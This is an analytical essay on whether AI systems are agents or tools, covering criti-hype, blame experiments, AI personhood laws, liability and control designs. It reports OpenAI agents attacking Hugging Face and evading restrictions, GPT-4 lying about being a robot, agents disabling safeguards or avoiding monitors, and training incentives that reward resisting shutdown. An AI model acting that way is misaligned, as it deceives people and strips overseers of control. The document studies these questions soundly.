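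The attack on Hugging Face is stronger evidence against them. In the 2025 guide, they say that risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed, but OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test, before any customer was using them in that way. The attack also shows that a leading company can get its restrictions on agents wrong. However, the restrictions that failed were familiar ones, such as keeping the agents off the internet and apart from one another. Better versions might have worked, so the attack does not show that control without alignment is impossible.

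A broader complaint about Harari's side is that "AI is different" can be impossible to disprove. Whenever someone cites a base rate from past technologies, its defenders can imagine a future system so powerful that the comparison no longer applies, and no observation can prove them wrong because that system does not exist yet. Scholars still disagree about what ended slavery, even with archives to study, so it seems rash to deduce what an unprecedented machine would do from the idea of intelligence alone.

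Harari could answer this complaint by naming results that would change his mind. For example, it would be good evidence against him if agents became much more capable and got much wider access over several years, yet overstepped their limits less and less often, including when they did not suspect a test. Defenders of the normal-technology view need to name such results too. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that many readers find their thesis almost tautological, and say that a sudden breakthrough in AI should not make anyone more sceptical of the thesis.

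### Whether the danger depends on agency

AI can be dangerous without being an agent. *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes engineered diseases as the most concrete catastrophic risk. A chatbot that only answers questions could help a person make such a pathogen. Franzen is less worried about AI killing everyone than about people using it to oppress and kill one another. Andreessen's greatest fear is that China will dominate AI. People would make the important decisions in all of these cases, so showing that AI is only a tool would not show that it is safe.

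Agency alone is not enough to make AI dangerous. In 2023 an anonymous developer set up an AI agent called ChaosGPT and gave it the goal of destroying humanity. It posted on Twitter that people were destructive and selfish and had to be eliminated, but it did essentially no harm. Nobody had to approve its steps, but it lacked the ability and access to achieve its goal.

An agent becomes dangerous in the way Harari fears when it also has the skill and access to cause serious damage. It can then do harm that no person intended, and it may find a way past safeguards that would stop a simpler machine. To pose this danger, the agent must make goal-directed decisions. It must also be able to adopt intermediate goals that nobody set, such as obtaining a password or avoiding a monitor, and to do something irreversible before anyone has a real chance to refuse. It does not need consciousness, the ability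 to reflect on its goals, or a final goal of its own.

Some AI agents have already met these conditions in a limited way, and very few earlier machines did. The history of tools is therefore a poor guide to how such an agent will respond to restrictions. Experiments on agents are better evidence, and the history of supervising people suggests which restrictions to try first. Neither yet provides a reliable estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

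## The charge that talk of AI agency is hype

Some critics think people who warn about AI agents are helping to sell them. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, called this kind of warning "criti-hype", meaning criticism that depends on a technology's inflated reputation and adds to it. His targets in the essay *You're Doing It Wrong* included *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 film in which former technology workers describe how social media manipulates its users.

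### How criti-hype works

Critics can spread a company's hype by believing it. When a company boasts that its product has extraordinary powers and a critic warns that those powers will ruin us, the public hears about them from someone who dislikes the company, which is more convincing than an advertisement.

In Pluralistic's *Don't believe Obama's Big Tech criti-hype*, the writer Cory Doctorow applies this to a 2022 speech in which Barack Obama blamed algorithms for radicalising people. Doctorow argues that Obama was repeating a sales pitch, since Google and Facebook charge advertisers extra by claiming that their algorithms can steer people's behaviour. He thinks the pitch is mostly false. When Facebook tried to get 61 million Americans to vote, it gained about 280,000 extra votes, or one for every 218 users. Doctorow is wrong that margins this small don't decide American elections, since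 Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by about a quarter of a percentage point. Still, getting one more vote from every 218 users is far from mind control. The same suspicion applies to Harari's account of Facebook in Myanmar, because nobody outside the company can measure how much the ranking contributed.

Vinsel's main objection to criti-hype is that it directs effort at imaginary problems. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper about AI products that cannot do what their makers promise, gives an example. US Senator Jeff Merkley feared that emotion-recognition software would let governments pick dissidents out of a crowd with great accuracy. That fear might lead to a ban on the software at protests. But the software can't reliably read emotions, and such a ban would still let employers reject applicants because of the software's mistakes. The ban would also support the makers' claim that their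 product works.

Vinsel also blames academics. According to Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he complained in 2024 that researchers who condemn technology's harms often study the latest inventions, which few people use yet, instead of the ones causing the harm.

His essay came out two years before Harari began calling AI the first tool that can make decisions. Critics do not seem to have used the word "criti-hype" about Harari by name, but they have used it about a letter he signed. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, that asked for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan called the letter criti-hype in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in AI Snake Oil, because it accepted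 OpenAI's account of how well GPT-4 compared with people.

Critics often conflate three charges against talk of AI agency: that it is false, that it helps the industry, and that it distracts people from present harms and whoever is responsible for them. Any of these could be true without the others.

### Whether the claim is false

The best evidence against a machine's supposed independence would be a person secretly doing the work, or a test that the machine fails. Doctorow's *I assure you, an AI didn't write a terrible "George Carlin" routine* (Pluralistic, 2024) gives a good example of hidden workers in Cruise, the self-driving taxi company, which employed 1.5 remote staff for every car. It also describes a story that was untrue. The US Air Force's head of AI testing told a conference that a drone had decided to kill its operator, who was getting in the way of its mission, but later admitted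 that this was only a thought experiment.

Such cases are a good reason to ask for records, which outside investigators did examine after the attack on Hugging Face.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make the more general case in *The AI Con* (2025) that "AI" is a marketing term. They prefer to ask what someone is automating, and they list five kinds of automation: making decisions, classifying, recommending, transcribing or translating, and generating text and images. Using one name for all of these gives each product some of the others' prestige. A chatbot's fluency, for example, can make people trust unrelated software that decides who gets welfare payments. Harari's broad use of "AI" encourages this mistake.

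Yet Bender and Hanna's own list includes software that automates "consequential decisions", such as setting bail and approving loans. They and Harari agree that software now settles matters that people used to settle, but Bender and Hanna deny that it has anything like human judgement. That is a good objection to the claim that AI makes reflective choices, but it does not rule out that AI agents make goal-directed decisions.

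People also see agency where there is none. Freire and colleagues describe a classic experiment in which people who watched a film of moving triangles and circles saw a story of pursuit, conflict and fear. Freire and colleagues suggest that even the grammar of "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" may encourage readers to imagine an intentional speaker. A user's feeling that a chatbot wants something is therefore weak evidence that it does. Tests of how agents respond when their actions stop working don't depend on that feeling.

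In *The Dangerous Populist Science of Yuval Noah Harari* (Current Affairs, 2022), the neuroscientist and evolutionary biologist Darshana Narayanan argues that Harari is unreliable. She lists errors in *Sapiens*, such as the claim that chimpanzees fight cheetahs, when the two live in different parts of Africa. She also quotes his prediction in *Homo Deus*, made a few years before Covid-19, that the age of helplessness before natural epidemics was probably over. Her most relevant example is a bracelet Harari imagined, which would track people's temperature, blood pressure and heart rate so that governments could learn what makes them laugh, cry or rage. She replies that an old enemy, a new lover or a cup of coffee can all make the heart race.

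Like Merkley, Harari mistakenly assumed that a worrying product would work. But Darshana Narayanan criticized Harari before he began calling AI an agent, and his errors about cheetahs can't refute that claim, though they are a reason to look for better evidence than his word.

### How some predictions turned out

Sceptics have been wrong too. In a 2022 essay, Darshana Narayanan quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who called the idea of algorithms attaining cognitive autonomy the "stuff of science fiction" for the foreseeable future. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack that nobody had asked for. The prediction has failed if cognitive autonomy means devising and carrying out such a plan, but it still holds if the term means having final goals of one's own.

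Horgan's *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School* quotes Bender and Hanna mocking the idea that AI is "on the verge of doing science for us". Their examples were a cure for cancer and a solution to global warming, and AI has produced neither. But by the end of November 2026, AI had disproved a famous conjecture of Erdős and done much of the work on the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so their scorn for the general idea now looks misplaced, at least for mathematics.

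The boosters' predictions have been no better. In 2020 Elon Musk told the *New York Times* that AI would be "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years. Darshana Narayanan wrote in 2022 that Musk was wrong. She was right about the date, since in early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 still often failed at tasks that take a person a few hours.

In 1957 Simon and Newell, two of the Logic Theorist's inventors, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, thirty years late, and the theorem arguably took until 2026. Anyone who called these predictions hype in 1957 was right about the next ten years, but would have been wrong to conclude that machines could never do these things.

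### Who gains from the claim

Critics who say that talk of agency helps the industry would need evidence that it increases sales or investment, or wins companies more favourable rules. Bender and Hanna report that venture capitalists put $27.1 billion into AI and machine learning in the second quarter of 2024, nearly half of their total investment. This doesn't show that warnings about AI's autonomy attracted the money, since investors could also see products that people were using. An experiment could test this by giving investors the same business plan with and without a warning about the product's autonomy, and comparing how much they offered.

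Companies do sometimes issue the warnings themselves. In 2023, industry leaders signed a statement about the risk of extinction, which Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm", according to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. The article also quotes Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation published the statement, saying that many people expressed such concerns privately. If so, the concerns were probably sincere, because a worry expressed only in private can't serve as advertising.

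Suleyman has an obvious commercial interest in AI, and a phrase like "an infinite inventor" could advertise the technology just as well as warn about it. In 2023 his start-up Inflection raised $1.3 billion from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia, and a few months later he published *The Coming Wave*, about how hard it will be to contain AI. He gave his TED talk about a "digital species" a month after joining Microsoft.

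Suleyman stands to gain from talk of AI agency, but that doesn't make his claims false. There is independent evidence that AI can produce new ideas and act without step-by-step instructions, so we don't have to take his word for those claims. His "digital species" metaphor has much less support. His advice against building self-replication or independent motives into AI deserves more trust than his praise of its powers, because following it would limit what his company could sell. The advice may still be self-interested, since customers also like to hear that a product is safe.

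Harari doesn't sell AI, but he does sell books and talks, and dramatic claims are good for that business. Current Affairs puts his sales at over 23 million copies by 2022 and his speaking fees at hundreds of thousands of dollars per appearance. He has also complained about hype himself, saying in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post that there is so much hype people struggle to understand what AI is.

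Criti-hype doesn't require a motive, so Harari could still be promoting AI even if he gains nothing from it. But he also warns that AI may escape its owner's control, which gives companies a reason not to buy it. The claim that AI can make decisions by itself probably helps sales more than this warning does.

### Attention and blame

Bender and Hanna begin their book with a US Senate forum on AI in late 2023, where Senator Chuck Schumer asked everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will destroy humanity. The answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna contrast this with the people Detroit police arrested because facial recognition software had misidentified them. One was Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant and began having contractions during eleven hours in custody. The software had matched her to footage of a car thief who was not visibly pregnant.

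These harms are real, but talk of doom may not be why they are neglected. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether such talk distracts people from present harms in three survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, and present harms still worried them more. This is good evidence against a distraction effect on public opinion. The evidence is weaker for legislators, because a committee that spends an hour on extinction can't use that hour to discuss wrongful arrests.

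Talk of agency could also change whom people blame. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) argues that human-like wording helps create the misperceptions that hype depends on. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Epstein, Levine and colleagues tested the effects of such wording after Christie's sold a computer-generated portrait for $432,500. About 320 people read about how a similar picture was made. One version described the AI as an artist's tool, and the other as an artist in its own right. Participants then rated how responsible the AI and various people were, and divided $400,000 in rewards or fines among the people.

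The "agent" version made people see the AI as more human-like and hold it more responsible. For two groups of equal size, the gap between their averages, measured in standard deviations, is roughly

2t / √df

where t is the test statistic and df is slightly less than the number of participants. The artist's responsibility fell by 2 × 3.375 / √293 ≈ 0.39 standard deviations, a modest effect. The artist's share of the money fell by about 0.6. But the technologist who had created the learning algorithm received *more* responsibility and more of the money. Calling the AI an agent therefore moved blame away from the person using it and towards the person who built it. This is the opposite of what critics fear when they say that such language excuses AI companies, though a picture is very different from a wrongful arrest.

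Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied what the AI did instead of what people called it. About 160 participants each read one of three stories in which a user talks to an AI and the AI then hacks bank accounts for money, and then rated the AI and the user separately from 0 to 100.

| Who chose what | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
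|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the hacking | 47 | 87 |
| The user chose the goal and the AI chose the hacking | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose both | 73 | 49 |

Blame shifted sharply when the AI chose the method, but hardly changed further when it also chose the goal. People seem to care about whether the agent took a harmful route that nobody had asked for, which is also what matters in the incidents of 2026. In another experiment, adding the developer to the story made people see the user, but not the AI, as less of a cause of the harm.

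Describing an AI as having chosen its own method may lead people to blame the user less, but this misleads them only if the description exaggerates the AI's independence. Doctorow reports that San Francisco police said they could not cite self-driving cars for traffic offences because "no one is driving them", even though Cruise had more remote staff than cars.

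## Laws and designs proposed because AI is said to be an agent

Since July 2026, California police have been able to send a manufacturer a notice, similar to a ticket, when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic rule. The rule works equally well whether the car counts as an agent or as a machine that its makers answer for. The same is true of several proposals that people defend by saying AI makes its own decisions, but others would make no sense if AI were only a tool.

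### Bots that pose as people

In a 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*, Daniel Dennett proposed that governments treat "counterfeit people" like counterfeit money. People accept a banknote because they trust it is real, and they trust a conversation partly because they think another person will answer for what is said. Dennett wanted AI companies to mark their products' output so that other devices could detect it, much as many photocopiers detect a pattern on banknotes and refuse to copy them. He also wanted severe penalties for anyone who made counterfeit people or passed them on. Harari used the same comparison at the Geneva summit that July, and called for prison sentences for executives who fail to guard against fake profiles on their platforms. He accepts AIs joining a conversation if they identify themselves.

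This ban doesn't depend on AI being an agent. A recorded voice that convinces a pensioner her grandson is calling does the same sort of harm without deciding anything. Dennett's own argument was based on how people react, because they find it almost impossible not to adopt the intentional stance towards anything that talks sensibly.

Whether AI is an agent affects whom a ban on bots posing as humans should cover. A California law in force since 2019 forbids people to use a bot to mislead others about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. The law applies to users who intend to deceive, which makes sense if the bot is only a tool. But nobody told GPT-4 to claim a vision impairment when a TaskRabbit worker asked whether it was a robot. A rule about users' intentions could miss such a lie, whereas a rule requiring developers to build chatbots that don't pretend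 to be human would cover it.

New York has taken the second approach for children. A law signed on 28 October prohibits a dozen features in companion chatbots when the user is under 18 (Levy 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). One is any suggestion that the chatbot is a real person with emotions, opinions or an actual relationship with the child. The state's attorney general can sue developers, and penalties include damages, shutting down the chatbot and destroying data. *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse) reports that providers will have to check users' ages by several methods, one of which must not rely on government identification. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act also covers adults, and requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with AI unless it is obvious.

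Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that parts of New York's law are so broad that it is hard to tell ordinary conversation from prohibited behaviour. For example, if a child asks which of two poems is better, a direct answer might count as suggesting that the chatbot has opinions. Dennett's rule would be easier to apply, because a chatbot can say that it is software and still answer the child's question.

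### Whether an AI can be a legal person

A legal person can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving a version of this status to the most sophisticated robots. These "electronic persons" would be responsible for compensating for any damage they caused. The Parliament worried that if a robot learned and acted unpredictably, its victims might be unable to prove that any human was at fault.

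More than 150 specialists objected to electronic personhood in an open letter in 2018, saying that it greatly overestimated what robots could do. Another problem is that robots own nothing. If a robot causes €500,000 of damage, its maker has put €50,000 in its account, and only the robot is liable, the victim loses €450,000 and the maker loses no more than the €50,000. Compulsory insurance would pay the victim without making the robot a person. The Commission never proposed electronic personhood, and in 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

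Several American states have instead ruled out AI personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that excludes AI, software and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code (FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025) records its passage). Utah's law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise AI personhood, according to AGORA's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024). The ban on recognition would matter if another state or country began granting personhood to AI.

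Bills in other states have not got as far. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a ban by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) shows no progress after 21 April. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which was still in committee in April, would also declare AI "nonsentient". A Missouri bill would also prevent an AI from being anyone's spouse, according to the official summary, the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746*.

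Sponsors of state bills to deny AI personhood generally argue that AI is a tool. Cody Maynard, who introduced Oklahoma's bill, said that AI should not have "any more rights than a hammer would", as quoted in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. Michele Reneau, the House sponsor of Tennessee's law, titled her defence of it *Machines are tools, people are persons*.

Harari reaches the same policy from the opposite premise, that AI is an agent and will soon be able to run a company without people. In the Davos speech that Digital Watch transcribed, he asked the leaders in the audience what they would do if the United States granted personhood to millions of AIs, which then started companies and sold financial products too complex for any human regulator to understand. He left the question open there, but in August 2026 he told *The Economist*'s podcast *Insider* that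 people need to resist AI rights now. IT之家's *《人类简史》作者赫拉利：现在就应抵制赋予AI权利* (2026) reports his reason, which was that AI, unlike animals, will take part in the debate about its own rights and manipulate it. AI companions would be especially persuasive, because they talk to their users for hours a day and learn what moves them.

Both premises support a ban, but how much the ban would achieve depends on which premise is true. Reneau says that AI systems already have voting authority on some company boards and that some have run for office through human proxies. She also says her law doesn't change corporate law, so it seems to leave room for a company whose human director signs whatever the software recommends. This gap hardly matters if AI is like a hammer, but it is large if Harari is right, because software could control property and lawsuits in the company's name. Closing it would require a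 rule that people make the company's important decisions and have a real chance to reject the software's recommendations.

### Whether an agent can be denied legal standing

The law has never closely matched legal standing to agency, so one can consistently call AI an agent without giving it an agent's standing in law. A dog chooses whom to bite, but its owner pays for the injury. New Zealand has made a river a legal person even though a river can't choose anything. Agency is a fact about how something behaves, whereas legal personhood is a status that governments give for many reasons, such as making it easier to do business or protecting a river.

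Slavery shows that this answer can be too easy. Roman slaves ran shops and negotiated contracts for their owners, yet Roman law treated them as property. This was not a logical contradiction, but it was a terrible injustice because slaves could suffer and had lives of their own to lead. If an AI also had interests of its own, the tension would be a real moral one, but making goal-directed decisions doesn't by itself show that an AI has interests.

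According to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), Microsoft says its AI is not conscious and rejects legal personhood, welfare and rights for it, while Anthropic says it is "deeply uncertain" whether Claude could have sentience or moral status. Microsoft would lose valuable property if its models became legal persons. In a survey of 582 AI researchers cited by The Regulatory Review, the median estimate was a 25% to 30% chance that some AI would have inner experience within a decade.

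The Regulatory Review's article accepts that companies should not be able to shift liability onto software, but objects that the state laws contain no provision for review when new evidence appears. It proposes that such laws expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a finding by a body such as the National Academies trigger a review. Legislators can repeal the laws, so the article overstates its case when it says they close the question permanently. But someone has to initiate a repeal, and a law can discourage research that it doesn't prohibit. After Congress banned the use of certain public health funds to promote gun control in 1996, funding for research on gun violence fell by 96%, though the ban did not cover research.

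The bills that declare AI nonsentient are harder to defend. News From The States' *Ohio's AI personhood ban risks outlawing future* objects that Ohio's bill decides a metaphysical question. The bill doesn't need to do this, since Tennessee excluded AI from its definition of "person" without mentioning feelings. Utah's law has been challenged on other grounds, with the Nonhuman Rights Project arguing that it violates the separation of powers. That case was still pending in June 2026.

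### One accident under two kinds of liability

Suppose a landlord buys an AI agent to run the boilers in a block of flats and tells it to cut the gas bill. The agent detects that a frost-protection setting keeps firing the boilers on cold nights, so it turns the setting off, although nobody told it to. During a freezing weekend the pipes burst and ruin €200,000 worth of a tenant's furniture and paintings.

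Under *product liability*, the tenant sues the developer. In the EU, she has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. She could argue that the developer should have locked the frost protection. The developer might reply that the landlord ignored the manual's advice and gave the agent an administrator's password. A new EU directive counts software as a product and requires courts to consider a product's ability to learn after it goes on sale. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. None of this depends on AI being an agent, since a faulty thermostat would lead to much the same arguments.

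The tenant could instead sue the landlord under the law of *principals and agents*, where "agent" has the narrower meaning of someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal. If a human caretaker had carelessly turned off the frost protection to save gas, the landlord would normally have to pay, even if he had chosen and supervised the caretaker well. The tenant would argue that the landlord should pay for the software's mistake on the same basis. But the usual rule makes an employer pay for an employee's wrong, and software can't commit a wrong in law because it isn't a person. A court would have to extend the rule, perhaps by asking whether a careful caretaker would have done the same.

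She can also make the simpler argument that the landlord is liable for his own negligence if he was careless in letting the agent run unsupervised, just as he would be for leaving a power saw running.

The best rule depends partly on who can prevent the accident most cheaply. Suppose such an accident causes a loss of €200,000 and happens in one building in 2,000 each year, so the expected annual loss is €100 per building. A lock on the setting would cost the developer €20 per building a year and prevent nine accidents in ten, saving €90. Weekly checks by a caretaker would cost the landlord €500. The lock is worth paying for and the checks are not, so liability should give the developer a reason to add the lock. If most accidents happened because landlords gave agents passwords the agents didn't need, the landlords would be better able to prevent them. The law doesn't have to choose between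 developer and landlord, because a victim can often sue both.

### Whether agent-based rules let companies shift the blame

Critics fear that treating AI as an agent will give companies an excuse to avoid responsibility for what it does. In a case that a Canadian tribunal decided in February 2024, Air Canada suggested that its website's chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told a grieving customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a discount after his flight. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 800 Canadian dollars.

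Margaryan writes that describing AI as a rival to humanity transfers agency from individuals to those who design and control the machines, though it seems to transfer it to the machines themselves. The personhood bans respond to a similar worry. Maynard said that his bill would prevent anyone from using AI to avoid accountability, according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026).

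The reply is that the law of principals and agents, applied to AI, would make companies liable for more than the law of tools does. Companies are liable for what their employees do in the course of their work, including acts the company never ordered and sometimes acts it forbade. The same rule would cover an AI's harmful methods even if nobody chose them. The excuse works only if the AI replaces the company as the liable party, which electronic personhood might have allowed.

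This reply is convincing but leaves a gap. Companies usually aren't liable for the mistakes of independent contractors, so a landlord could say that the boiler agent was the developer's contractor, while the developer could say that the landlord was in charge. California law partly prevents this. Since January 2026, people who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm can't defend themselves in a civil case by saying that the AI caused it autonomously. They can still argue that they were careful or that someone else was at fault. A rule like this lets courts find that an agent chose its own method without excusing anyone for that reason.

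### Agents that refuse to break the law

All of these rules make people pay for harm. In 2025 the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed building "law-following" AI agents, which would refuse illegal actions even when those actions served the people they worked for. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the idea comes from the law of principals and agents, which assumes that human agents have their own duty to obey the law. A landlord who wants to drive out tenants by illegally cutting off their heating needs a caretaker willing to do it, unless he has a perfectly obedient AI.

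O'Keefe and colleagues would place legal duties directly on AI agents, which doesn't require giving the agents rights. They are most concerned with high-stakes settings such as government, where an official could use AI to do what civil servants or soldiers would refuse to do.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) describes difficulties in applying existing laws to AI. Many laws depend on a person's intent, a concept that is hard to apply to software. An act that is harmless when one person does it may also be harmful when AI does it at great speed or scale. For instance, large numbers of agents might learn to get around the rules against manipulating financial markets. An agent could then obey every existing law and still do damage that the law was meant to prevent.

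This proposal does need the premise that AI is an agent. An engineer can build a photocopier that won't copy banknotes, but nobody could build in rules for every law and situation. A law-following system therefore has to recognise when a law applies to what it is about to do, then stop or find another way to reach its goal. The proposal is still mostly a subject of research, in a field that *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls legal alignment.

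### Keeping AI a tool

Engineers could also avoid many of these problems by not building agents. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised researchers who assumed that very capable AI would be an agent. He gave Google Maps as an example of an alternative. It is much better than people at planning routes, but it only displays the result. The user can follow the route, ignore it or ask for another.

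Karnofsky described the difference between an agent and a "tool AI" as one step in a program. Both first calculate which action would do most to increase some quantity. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool AI shows the user the action, its likely effects and some alternatives.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the researchers he was criticising, replied that people can check a driving route but might not be able to check a very clever plan. A person who follows a plan without understanding it is in control only in name. Another difficulty is that a tool can easily be turned into an agent. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a model that answered questions. About two weeks later Toran Bruce Richards, a programmer outside the company, published AutoGPT, software that turned the model into an agent by running it in a loop.

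The writer Gwern Branwen had predicted this sort of pressure in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argued that a company that stuck to tools would lose out for two reasons. Waiting for people to approve and carry out each action is slow and expensive. Agents would also be better at *thinking*, because a system that can act can choose which data to look at, run experiments and decide how long to work on a problem.

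Suppose an agent needs 200 steps to finish a job, at three seconds a step. The job takes 10 minutes without approvals, 110 minutes if a person spends 30 seconds approving each step, and 15 minutes if the person approves only the riskiest 5% of steps. Companies therefore have a strong economic reason to drop most approvals, but a much weaker one to drop the last few.

### Whether the spread of agents bears Branwen out

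Events since 2025 have largely supported Branwen's view. The leading AI companies now sell agents that write software and do office work. *Microsoft revamps responsible AI rules amid agentic risks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Microsoft listed the spread of agentic systems among the trends behind the latest revision of its responsible AI rules. In 1994 the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni predicted that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone found a credible way to make them safe. *Superintelligence and Law* concludes that society has not rejected them.

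Some evidence also supports Branwen's second reason. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem could run code, look things up and exchange messages, and the small model in Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiment did much better when it could see the results of its earlier attempts.

Even so, tools may survive. Biologists still use programs that only predict the shapes of proteins, and there is little reason to turn these into agents. Many people who use AI agents also require approval for risky actions, even though this slows the work. Branwen's argument is about companies competing without restrictions, so a law making every competitor require such approvals could change the result. The law would have to apply widely, because companies outside its reach could still gain by dropping the approvals.

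### Bengio's Scientist AI

The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, accepts that companies are building agents and thinks this could end in catastrophe. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would produce theories to account for data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions. In June 2025 Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea. As of late 2026 Scientist AI is still a research programme, while the leading commercial models are built to act.

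A Scientist AI would answer with probabilities and take account of every plausible theory, not only the likeliest. This would let it serve as a guardrail, software that checks what an agent is about to do. In the case of the boilers, suppose it considers two theories. There is a 90% chance that the building has a second system to protect its pipes, in which case turning off the setting has a 0.1% chance of causing a burst. There is a 10% chance that no second system exists, in which case the chance of a burst is 50%. Together these give

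P(burst) = 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 5.1%

If the guardrail blocks anything with more than a 1% chance of serious damage, it blocks this action. A system that relied only on the most likely theory would have estimated the chance at 0.1% and allowed the action.

The causal test of agency suggests a way to check whether a Scientist AI is an agent. If it is not, its answers should stay the same when their effects change. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can make depositors panic, and a system that chose forecasts for their effects would be steering events. A system trained only for accuracy should not do this, though researchers would have to ensure that its training does not reward self-fulfilling forecasts.

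The case for Scientist AI depends heavily on the premise that agency is what makes AI dangerous. The design would do less to stop people from misusing accurate answers. It also shares tool AI's weakness, because someone could put it in a loop that keeps asking what a skilled agent would do next. It has better commercial prospects as a guardrail, since companies could keep their agents and use it to check them. But a guardrail is useful only if the agent can't get around it, and OpenAI's agents got around restrictions in July 2026.

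### Suleyman's limits and Microsoft's draft code

Suleyman wants AI to act, but within limits. His proposals in *The Coming Wave* include safety research, outside audits, international treaties, and using the small number of companies that make advanced chips as "choke points" to slow development. The book recommends containment for biotechnology as well as AI. DNA synthesisers make no decisions, so the case for containment doesn't depend on AI being an agent.

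His later idea of "humanist superintelligence" does respond to agency. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes very advanced systems that work on particular problems and tend to specialise in one field, without "high degrees of autonomy". He told Semafor that such systems could not have total autonomy, improve themselves or set their own goals, according to Briefly's *Microsoft's superintelligence plan puts people first*. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) adds that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability. If Branwen is right, that promise would put Microsoft at a disadvantage, because rivals could sell more capable systems.

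On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models, which Suleyman described to Reuters as a sort of constitution. He called the attack on Hugging Face "a warning shot". Under the draft, models must never resist correction or shutdown and must communicate in ways people can understand. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that models may not expand the goals their operators set. Models may delegate work only to AI that follows rules at least as strict and accepts shutdown. The draft also bans models from assisting cyberattacks, and users can't override that ban. Microsoft invited comments for six weeks and plans to use a revised version to guide its models from 2027.

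A rule against resisting shutdown would be pointless for a hammer. It makes sense for a system that pursues a goal, because such a system usually can't reach its goal once it is off. The draft's answer is that a model that breaks the code has failed, even if it completes the task. Whether this works in training depends on how the developers score the model. Suppose that finishing a task scores 1 and failing scores 0, and that a model that ignores a shutdown order finishes 90% of the time. If the developers notice 80% of violations and score them 0, ignoring the order still earns an average of

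0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18

If accepting shutdown scores 0 because the task is unfinished, training will favour resistance. The developers would have to score accepted shutdowns above 0.18, or score the violations they catch well below zero. If each caught violation scored −1, for example, ignoring the order would earn an average of 0.18 − 0.8 = −0.62. Even then, a trained habit can fail in a new situation, so the company also needs a switch that the model can't reach.

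The rule about goals is harder to apply. An agent has to adopt intermediate goals to do anything complicated, and operators want many of them. Turning off frost protection to save gas arguably doesn't expand the goal, because the landlord asked for a smaller gas bill. A rule against removing safeguards without permission would deal with that case better.

Microsoft's code thus assumes that its models can pursue goals and resist control, but it rejects any claim they might have to rights. Harari also recommends recognizing AI's agency without granting it personhood. This position is consistent as long as the models have no interests of their own.

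The table sorts the proposals by what each assumes about AI.

| Proposal | Premise it needs | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on bots that pose as people | That AI can talk convincingly; agency matters only for lies that no user requested | New York's law for under-18s starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Denying AI legal personhood | Either; sponsors say AI is a tool, Harari says it is an agent | Law in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee |
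| Electronic personality | That robots act too independently for a person always to be at fault | Dropped in the EU |
| Product liability | None about agency; a faulty tool is enough | New EU rules for software start within days |
| Liability as a principal | That AI acts on someone's behalf much as an employee does | Established for human employees, unsettled for AI |
| No defence that the AI acted autonomously | Either | Law in California |
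| Law-following AI | That AI can recognise a legal duty and change its plan | A research proposal |
| Tool AI | That capable AI need not be an agent | Survives in specialised programs; companies mostly compete on agents |
| Scientist AI | That agency is a main source of danger and engineers can leave it out | Under development at LawZero |
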